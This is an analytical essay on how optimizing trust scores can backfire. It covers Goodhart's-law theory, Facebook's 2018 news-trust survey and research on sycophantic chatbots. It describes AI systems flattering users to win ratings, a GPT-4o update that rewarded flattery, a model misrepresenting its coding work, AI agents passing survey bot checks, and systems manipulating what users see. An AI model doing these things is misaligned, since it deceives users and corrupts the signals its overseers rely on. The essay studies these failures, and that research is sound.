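Assuming normal distributions can make optimization look safer than it is, because extreme errors are so rare in them. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as the number of people who see an online post. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. So if $e$ has a much heavier tail than $a$, the action with the highest trust score is likely to have a rare, extreme effect on survey answers.

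*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the real gain from demanding higher scores depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the real gain keeps growing as the required score rises. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected real gain eventually falls back to that of an action picked at random.

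El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the effect weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. For heavy-tailed errors they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction of the options smaller than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal across the options. With a correlation of 0.9, one should be no choosier than taking the top 49%, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Picking the single best of 1,000 actions would require a correlation of about 0.9999995, which no survey question will ever have. The rule can be far too cautious, though. In one of their own cases, where both the goal and the errors have heavy tails, harm set in only at about the top one in four million, whereas the errors were small enough for the formula to give one in 256.

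Both of these papers mostly assume that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When both quantities are normal, they derive the same fraction as in the formula for $E[a \mid b]$. They call the result benign because the goal keeps improving among the very highest scores, even though the score becomes less and less informative about it. They conclude that dependence doesn't change this. However, they also assume that the goal varies more than the error, which is the condition that keeps the real gain from turning negative.

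That assumption is doubtful for a system that shapes what people read. Indonesia's sudden rise in measured trust suggests that people's survey answers change more easily than their behavior. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest errors occur where the goal's value is lowest. In that case, raising the score drives the goal down to its minimum.

A trust score can't exceed 100%, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe in their theorems because no error can be arbitrarily large. But a bound doesn't prevent the loss in the last row of the table. If one unit is a percentage point, the score there rises by 8.6 points, well within the possible range, and trustworthiness still falls.

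Even if errors have light tails and average zero at every level of real effect, real improvement can stop growing as the trust score rises if the errors are not independent of the real effect. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors occur only among options of middling real value. Trust could work like that if publicity greatly raised the scores of minor schemes but did nothing for those of slow, serious reforms. The highest scores would then all go to minor schemes, and the real gain would stop growing however high the score went.

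Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found their scores consistent with light tails. Yet in earlier experiments with reward models, real performance fell when optimization went too far. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on quality, with some bad answers earning high scores because they are bad in ways the model rewards. If trust scores behave similarly, actions that raise survey answers by making conduct worse are a bigger worry than rare, extreme errors.

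Such dependence can arise when a system changes the people who judge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that asks a user whether to show more or less of something. The user's answers drift towards whatever the recommender has already shown. Its designers test 100,000 settings on a simulated user who is less suggestible than the real one. Test results and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the settings. The setting that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user, with whom another setting would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard so simple a model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that picking the setting with the best test result can be a terrible choice even when the correlation is high.

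Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel. In the table's second row, averaging two measures with independent errors would raise the real gain from 1.0 to 1.4. Two survey questions about strangers would probably help less, because the same persuasive message would change the answers to both. A better second measure would be one that persuasion can't easily change, such as the share of lost wallets that people return.

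### How a system could move the answers alone

The most obvious way to raise a trust score is persuasion. A chatbot could tell millions of people that strangers are mostly honest, choosing the examples each of them would find most convincing, and it would be even more persuasive if it had already won their confidence through flattery. This isn't always bad. Correcting the Americans who underestimated how many people would return a wallet full of money would have left them better informed. But a trust score rises in the same way whether the message is true or false.

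A system could also hide betrayals. Suppose strangers keep faith in 60% of dealings, and a platform shows its users every story of honesty but only half the stories of cheating. Out of every 100 dealings, users would hear about 60 good ones and 20 bad ones, so strangers would appear to keep faith 75% of the time. Hiding complaints also weakens people's incentive to be honest. A builder who was honest only because other customers would hear about any cheating no longer has that reason. The same action raises $e$ and lowers $a$, which could produce the negative correlation in the table.

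The score can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because it depends on who answers. If 40% of a population is trusting, and 12% of trusting people respond to a survey but only 8% of the others do, measured trust is 50%. A system that sent out survey invitations could produce this result by learning whom to invite, and when, to get the most trusting replies. Pollsters adjust their samples for characteristics such as age and education, but that corrects the error only as far as those characteristics explain who is trusting.

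Finally, an AI system could answer surveys in people's place. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed online surveys as an invented person and kept its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. When Westwood instructed it to favour one side, its political opinions shifted heavily, but the party it claimed to support stayed the same. He calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have changed who led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), each response cost about five cents.

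A trust score is harder to shift than a narrow election lead. In a survey of 1,000 people, 40% of whom give the trusting answer, adding 91 false trusting answers would raise the result to 45%. Some online panels may already contain a larger share of automated answers than that. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests on seven platforms for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, though some who failed may have been people pasting in text or looking up answers. Those who failed were also more tolerant of using AI to complete surveys, which noticeably raised average tolerance on the worst platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

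Other researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Its lead author thinks even those came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots. The survey company Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, also argue that Westwood overstates the danger by treating separate risks as one. Mechanical Turk is the worst platform by a wide margin in both sets of measurements, so the risk depends heavily on where a researcher recruits.

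They also measure a different threat from the one that matters here. Most fake respondents want the survey fee and don't care about the result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the only agent that escaped all the tests it faced cost $6.23 per survey, against a fee of $1, which they take as a sign that such agents are unlikely to be common. That reasoning holds for people who want the fee, but a system whose goal is a higher trust score would gain from the answers themselves. Filtering is only a partial defence. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does it reliably.

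Westwood expects surveys to be largely immune if they recruit people by random telephone dialling or from address lists. These surveys are slow and expensive, so a developer who wanted to test 1,000 actions would be tempted to use cheap online panels or AI models that imitate respondents. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, report for Pew that such models estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A system trained on the models' answers would learn to raise trust among simulated people, and the developer would still need to survey real people to find out whether their trust had changed.

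## Facebook's 2018 survey of which news sources people trust

In January 2018, Facebook added a trust score to its ranking algorithm, based on a survey about trust in news websites. This is a rare case of a large company using answers to a trust question to steer an automated system, although the survey measured neither societal trust nor trust in AI. Researchers tested the idea within weeks.

Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced that the feed would favour publications that a representative sample of American users rated as trustworthy. Publishers with low ratings might reach fewer people, which mattered because about 24% of their online traffic came from Facebook, according to Fox Business' *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

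The survey had two questions, which Kantrowitz printed in full in *This Is Facebook's News Survey*. The first was "Do you recognize the following websites", with the answers yes and no. The second was "How much do you trust each of these domains?", with five answers from "entirely" to "not at all".

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company wasn't comfortable judging publishers itself. The BBC's *Facebook to use surveys to boost ‘trustworthy’ news* reports that he had considered asking outside experts but thought this "would likely not solve the objectivity problem". Mosseri told the Wall Street Journal that media organizations disagreed massively about what makes a publication credible.

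Users disagreed too. The Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why* found in a 2018 survey that Americans on the left rated CNN's trustworthiness at 7.08 out of 10 on average, while those on the right rated it at 2.4. To deal with this disagreement, Zuckerberg looked for "broadly trusted" sources, meaning sources trusted even by people who didn't follow them. According to Nieman Lab, Mosseri defined broad trust as trust among people with a wide range of reading habits. He explained that Facebook was not simply counting votes, so a publisher with a small, devoted readership would gain nothing if everybody else distrusted it.

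Facebook also discarded the answers of people who did not recognize a source. Zuckerberg described the result as the ratio of people who trusted a source to those familiar with it. The people familiar with a national newspaper include many who never read it, but most of those who recognize an obscure website may be its readers, so the website's ratio can't show whether anyone else would trust it.

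### How well ordinary users judged news sites

The psychologist David Rand initially thought Facebook's plan was a terrible idea for many reasons, then realized he could test it. In *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2018) put Facebook's questions to 1,010 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. They asked about 60 websites, divided roughly equally among mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites that give slanted accounts of real events, and sites that publish invented stories. For the 2019 published version, they added 970 people from another survey platform and asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the same sites.

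The table shows average trust ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5, as reported in MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news*.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream news, but both distrusted the other sites. Respondents even trusted some mainstream outlets they disliked more than slanted sites on their own side. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans gave CNN 0.34 and the right-wing site Breitbart 0.27, according to the journalism magazine CJR. Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and the left-wing site Crooks and Liars 0.19.

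When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the fact-checkers'. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.58 correlation between societal trust and returned wallets, because Pennycook and Rand deliberately included many very bad websites, and much of the agreement came from both groups giving those sites very low ratings. As Nieman Lab notes, the public and the fact-checkers disagreed much more when the comparison covered only mainstream outlets. The ratings were therefore good evidence for demoting the worst sites but much weaker evidence for promoting one newspaper over another, and Facebook planned to use its score for both purposes.

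The results also depended on including ratings from people who didn't recognize a site. When Pennycook and Rand excluded those ratings, as Facebook intended to do, the gap in trust between mainstream and other sites became much smaller.

Rand's explanation is that most people who know a fake news site like fake news. People who haven't heard of a site tend to distrust it, so discarding their answers removes the strongest sign that something is wrong with it. The next table shows the effect with invented figures, assuming that nobody trusts a site they don't recognize.

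| Website | People who recognize it | Share of those who trust it | Share of everyone who trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Fake news site | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Small, careful science site | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Facebook's ratio, in the third column, ranks the fake site above the newspaper. The last column corrects that mistake but puts the science site almost level with the fake one. Rand acknowledged this trade-off in Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018). Counting everyone's ratings keeps out bad sites but also good new ones, while counting only ratings from people who know a site lets in both. He suggested showing people a random sample of a site's articles before they rate it, though this would be slower and more expensive.

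Facebook made this choice because it wanted to avoid hurting small publishers. Mosseri said the score was a big signal for publishers on which Facebook had data and "not a signal at all" for the rest. If so, the score would not have affected many obscure fake sites, because too few people recognized them. Fake sites that enough people recognized could have received undeservedly high scores.

Some people may also say they recognize a website they have never seen. Good Authority's *Facebook wants its users to drive out fake news* gives the example of the *Denver Guardian*, an invented newspaper whose name resembles those of the *Denver Post* and the *Guardian*. Someone who knows the real papers could easily say they recognize the fake one and trust it somewhat. One of the fake sites in Pennycook and Rand's test, news4ktla.com, had a name similar to that of KTLA, a real Los Angeles television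 station.

Pennycook and Rand tested only the filter that Facebook had announced, not Facebook's adjustment for reading habits. That adjustment might have repaired some of the damage, since fans of a fake site may have similar reading habits. Facebook did not publish the adjustment, but researchers have tested a related idea.

For *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. For each website, they calculated the variance of its visitors' positions, which is 0 if all visitors are strong Republicans and 9 if they are split evenly between the two extremes. They compared these variances with reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on standards such as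 accountability and financial transparency.

Sites with more politically mixed audiences tended to be more reliable. The correlation was 0.38 after adjusting for the audience's average politics, while the number of visitors had almost no correlation with reliability (0.03). When Bhadani and colleagues added audience diversity to a simple recommendation algorithm, it suggested more reliable sites, especially to people who had been visiting the least reliable ones. The algorithm still predicted which sites people would visit almost as well as before.

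This supports Mosseri's idea that breadth matters, although visiting a site is different from trusting it. A correlation of 0.38 also leaves most of the variation in reliability unexplained. The study used past browsing data, so it could not show how websites would respond if a platform rewarded them for mixed audiences. Bhadani and colleagues warn that an attacker could promote a site by creating fake accounts with varied politics.

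### When raters know that their answers count

A trust survey that works well when nothing depends on it may work badly once people know their answers have consequences. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this with 984 Americans in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* Each person rated 30 websites, ten from each of the three categories, using Facebook's two questions. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that they would share the overall results with Facebook, with the goal of showing content from highly trusted sites to more users. The other half were not told this.

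If people wanted to help their own side, we would expect those who knew about the ranking to exaggerate their ratings, and some apparently did. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same site was slightly larger in the informed group. This is fairly weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3.5% of the time and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

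The ratings still separated good sites from bad ones about as well when people were told about the ranking. Their correlation with fact-checkers' ratings was 0.877 in the informed group and 0.868 in the other. Across both groups, mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the rest on the five-point scale. Telling people about the ranking reduced that gap by an estimated 0.02 points, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 0.13 to an increase of about 0.08. A large loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

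Epstein and colleagues explain that the exaggerations cancelled out. Suppose Democrats rate a left-leaning site 3.0 and Republicans rate it 2.0, for an average of 2.5. Once they know the answers count, Democrats rate it 3.2 and Republicans rate it 1.8. The gap between the parties grows from 1.0 to 1.4, but the average is still 2.5.

This works only if both parties exaggerate equally and have equal weight. Facebook's filter could easily give one party more weight. If nine in ten people who recognize the site are Democrats, and Facebook drops everyone else's answers, the same exaggeration raises the site's score from 2.9 to 3.06. Epstein and colleagues counted people who didn't recognize a site, so their reassuring result applies to a better-designed survey than the one Facebook described.

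People may not have believed that an academic survey would change anyone's feed, so raters might also behave worse on Facebook. Epstein and colleagues accept that users might exaggerate more if the platform itself asked, but they point out that most Americans don't care enough about politics to lie in a survey for their party's benefit. Inviting a random sample of users, as pollsters do, also makes it hard for an organized group to flood the results.

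Facebook users also had less reason to inflate their ratings than buyers in online marketplaces, since they didn't deal personally with news publishers and each had only a tiny influence on a publisher's score.

Publishers had a much stronger incentive than raters to influence the results, but the experiment did not include them. It recorded answers to one survey about websites that had no chance to react. Over several years, a publisher could advertise to become better known, choose a name that sounds familiar, ask its readers to answer "entirely" if the survey appeared, or avoid accurate stories that would anger half the country. Tom Gara, an editor at BuzzFeed, thought the plan sounded like very good news for publishers that neither side hated, according to Japan Today's *Facebook to prioritize 'trustworthy' news based on surveys*. Some publishers might instead have reported more carefully,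 as Facebook presumably hoped. An experiment on raters can't show which response would be more common, so it tests only part of what Goodhart's law predicts.

### What became of the trust score

In May 2018 Zuckerberg told a meeting of news executives that Facebook was already using the score to promote some publishers' posts and demote others', and that it would "dial up the intensity" over time, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook has started boosting content from news outlets* (2018). Vice reported that Joseph Kahn, then managing editor of the *New York Times*, objected that the institutional values of good news organizations should transcend any individual's opinion.

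The company then surveyed users in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, at first without letting the results affect their feeds, according to The Express Tribune. By 2 July 2018 it was favouring broadly trusted sources in those five countries and India, and it added Brazil in August.

Nobody had shown that the method would work in these countries. Pennycook and Rand had surveyed only Americans, and Epstein and colleagues later wrote that platforms should not use the method elsewhere until researchers had tested it there. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the public broadcaster was the most trusted type of news brand in Britain, Germany and Italy but among the least trusted in Spain, partly because people thought the government interfered with it. Spaniards also had more trust in news outlets that had started online than in traditional ones. A rule that identified trustworthy publishers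 in one country might therefore favour different kinds of publisher in another.

Facebook was still using the survey in September 2021, when it published a list of the kinds of content it demoted. *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* (Tobitt, 2021) reports that the list included posts from "broadly untrusted" publishers and that Facebook continued to boost publishers that did well in the survey. The company did not disclose how much a demotion reduced a post's reach.

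Facebook had stopped demoting broadly untrusted publishers by March 2023. In its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Facebook's parent company, Meta, says it removed the entry on them that month because it no longer used the signal for ranking. It doesn't say why it stopped using the signal or name a replacement. The guidelines cover only demotions, so they don't show whether the boost for trusted publishers ended at the same time.

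Meta later dropped other measures of quality. In July 2025 it removed fourteen more entries, including one on "click-gap", which had demoted websites that got a disproportionate share of their traffic from Facebook. That measure relied on how people reached a site rather than on what they said about it. In January 2025 Meta had also replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which ordinary users debunk false claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. Meta was again relying on users' judgement, but of individual posts rather than whole publishers.

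Facebook never published any publisher's trust score or the list of publishers in the survey. It also never published the formula that combined the answers with people's reading habits, the weight of the score in the ranking, or any measurement of whether the score improved the news people saw. In 2018 it said individual scores would give an incomplete picture of how it ranked stories. In 2021 its head of integrity policy, Jason Hirsch, said Facebook kept the details of its demotions secret "for adversarial reasons", because publishers could use them to get around the rules.

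That is a reasonable concern, and eBay's experiment with a hidden quality score may have worked partly for the same reason. But secrecy also prevented anyone outside Facebook from checking whether publishers had learned to raise their scores without becoming more reliable. Publishers could see only that their traffic had gone up or down, and any of the other signals in the ranking might have caused the change.

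Outsiders can measure how visible different kinds of news are on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news lost visibility over those years, especially news from low-quality sources. When Facebook reversed course in 2025, reactions to news increased, again most for low-quality sources. Facebook stopped demoting untrusted publishers during the decline, so other changes to the algorithm must have been able to reduce the visibility of low-quality news without that demotion. But Facebook changed too many things between 2018 and 2025 for these figures to show how much the trust score contributed while it was in use.

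## Chatbots that users trust more when they are flattered

News publishers could respond to Facebook's trust score only slowly, but a chatbot can affect its own rating within minutes because it has just been talking to the person who rates it. If people give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, developers who train on those ratings will get more agreeable chatbots, even if the advice gets worse. These ratings measure trust in AI rather than societal trust. But people often ask chatbots how to deal with friends, partners and colleagues, so the advice also affects how people treat one another.

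AI researchers call a model's excessive agreement, flattery or validation "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in 11 models, then tested its effects on 2,405 people in three preregistered experiments (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). A single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they trusted the chatbot more.

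### How often the models took the user's side

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven open-weight models. Cheng and colleagues gave them three sets of prompts and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
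| Posts whose authors a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, averaged over the three sets. For the advice questions, the human baseline was 39% and the models' reported difference from it was 48, which implies a rate of about 87%, more than double the human rate.

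The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% by design, because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned, though individual readers may well have disagreed. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the advice questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate means it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. That is still a lot, given that one of the statements described copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

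The figures changed slightly before publication. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported a gap of 50% overall and 47% on advice questions. It included only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, but its estimates of how flattery affected their judgement were the same.

### What one conversation did to people

In two of the experiments, people in the United States imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. The forum's users had judged the person in that position to be wrong, but participants did not know this. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and answered questions on seven-point scales. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The other, with 801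 people, also varied whether the researchers said that a person or an AI had written the reply.

The remaining experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models did, and another to disapprove.

The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering adviser compared with a critical one, in points on the seven-point scales.

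| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, label varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
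| Willingness to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve matters, or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, people were about 10% less willing to do this after flattery and about 25% more convinced that they were in the right. In their messages to the other person, three quarters of the people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattery. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person or considered that person's point of view less often.

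The effect on trust is modest for any one person. Judging by its margin of error, the gain of 0.45 points in the live chats is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many flattered users trusted the chatbot less than the average criticised user did. But a company comparing two versions of a chatbot looks at average trust. With 10,000 users on each version, the difference in averages would typically vary by only about 0.02 points by chance, so the company would almost certainly find that users trusted the flattering version more. Users' willingness to repair the quarrel also fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the company would miss this unless it asked users about it.

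A developer who chose between the two versions by their trust scores would pick the one that made people behave in a less trustworthy way toward one another. The selection model gave a negative result when the actions that raised the score most also tended to make conduct worse, and this is an experimental example. The extra trust was also unwarranted, because flattery was no reason to rate the chatbot higher for integrity. Participants often called flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the experiment that labelled the adviser as human or AI, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

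It is less clear how far this effect extends to societal trust. The quarrels were mostly with people the participants knew, the outcomes were mainly intentions, and nobody answered the generalized-trust question. Someone who refuses to apologize to a sister may still return a stranger's wallet. A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), suggests one way the effect could spread. People who find others tiring to deal with may avoid them more, which would leave them with less experience for judging how far others deserve trust.

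### Whether the comparison is fair

The experiments compared flattery with criticism but included no neutral adviser, so flattery may have raised trust or criticism may have lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. A developer who trains on trust ratings would be tempted to favor flattery over criticism either way, but an ordinary user would want to know whether a chatbot that keeps its opinions to itself does any harm.

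Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*. Meng accepted the causal finding but doubted the human baseline. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange, Meng pointed out that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other.

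The researchers replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI system to play, and that users often expect several roles at once. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many people see AI as a neutral source. Their results held when they used paid online workers as the baseline instead, but they conceded that nobody knows how friends or relatives would compare.

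Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. A friend who always agrees with you also differs from a chatbot that does, because you probably know the friend is biased.

Meng also warned that less flattery might mean less perceived empathy, which is part of what attracts users. The experiment on style gives some reason to think developers could avoid this. Warmth did not significantly change people's view of the quarrel, so a chatbot could be kind in tone and still tell a user to apologize. When the tone was warm, people also seem to have trusted the integrity of a critical adviser nearly as much as that of a flattering one. Warmth reduced flattery's estimated advantage of 0.61 by 0.57, though the margin of error on that reduction extends almost to zero.

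It may be hard to train a chatbot to be warm without also making it sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after training for warmth. Each model answered the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". This separated errors caused by deferring to the user from errors the model would have made anyway. The paper reports that training for warmth can increase both kinds.

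### An honest label that lowers trust

Honesty can also reduce measured trust. In the experiment that varied the label, an AI wrote every reply, but only some participants were told this. The rest were told the adviser was human. Although the text was identical, they trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more, rated the advice 0.64 points higher in quality, and were more willing to ask again.

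The false label therefore raised trust in the adviser's integrity by more than the 0.68 points that flattery added. If the two effects add up, a chatbot that flattered people and posed as human would score almost 1.8 points higher than one that criticised them and admitted to being an AI. Training a system to raise this score would reward it for deceiving people through flattery, and reward it more for posing as human.

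The label did not significantly change how much the advice influenced people. Those who knew they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less, but flattery made them about as sure of themselves and about as reluctant to apologize as those who did not know. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three kinds of label against no label and reached a similar result. A fall in measured trust is therefore poor evidence that people have become more careful, and a regulator who judged such labels by it would wrongly conclude that they had protected people.

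### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into this problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. It released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested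 separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen without any signal being wrong. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the weight on approval is $w$, the frank reply's advantage is

$$[0.8(1-w) + 0.5w] - [0.6(1-w) + 0.8w] = 0.2 - 0.5w$$

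The frank reply gets the higher combined score as long as approval has less than 40% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the frank reply's lead on the main signal is unchanged.

OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Its pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

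Those reactions were unlikely to reveal the problem. User approval was both a training target and, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, one of the measures OpenAI used to compare model versions before release. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on the test for the same reason it had done well in training. The testers were useful because they judged the replies differently.

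OpenAI was not training on a trust question. Its explanation is also its own early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one signal at a time. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raised ratings of both quality and trust, so a developer who replaced the thumbs ratings with the question "How much do you trust this chatbot?" would probably have had much the same problem.

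OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually noticed that the advice had been bad, but someone who accepts a chatbot's account of a quarrel, never apologizes and loses a friend may blame the friend. People in the experiments were also more willing to return to a flattering adviser, so counting returning users would not solve the problem.

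OpenAI's other remedies do not depend on what users like. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if users rated it highly.

### What developers reported in 2026

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and later ones may behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance. In that test, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and tries to get it to break OpenAI's rules against encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships. Emotional reliance is related to flattery but different from it, since a chatbot could urge a user to see more of their friends and still tell them that they were right in every quarrel.

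The same card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in difficult coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Tests like this come closer to measuring trustworthiness than user surveys do, because evaluators can compare what the model said it had done with what it did. They can't check advice about a quarrel this way, because there is no such record to compare it with.

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

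These percentages are not comparable with the 51% for the Reddit posts, because the methods differ and the Reddit sample contained only people whom others had judged to be wrong. But they suggest that an overall average can hide the problem where it matters most for trust between people. A classifier also has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it can detect that Claude gave way under pressure but not that the user's husband would have told a different story.

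### Whom people say they trust

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which polls people in many countries about AI, runs a regular set of indicators called the Global Pulse. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* reports that members of the public ranked several kinds of adviser and authority by how much they trusted each to act in their best interest. Chatbots came second, behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. Respondents also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them.

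CIP's later *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports similar figures. People trust public research institutions more than chatbots, and 55% trust chatbots while about 34% trust AI companies.

Jackson finds this gap worrying because a doctor has a legal duty to patients and a representative answers to voters, while a chatbot has no such duty to its users. A chatbot's replies also depend on how its company trains it, so it is odd to trust the replies while distrusting the company. The GPT-4o update showed how quickly a company can change the character of a chatbot that people rely on.

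Each round of the survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the 21-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but part of it may come from the wording. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the survey asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether AI companies "do what is right". A person could reasonably think that a chatbot gives them good advice and that its maker treats artists or employees badly.

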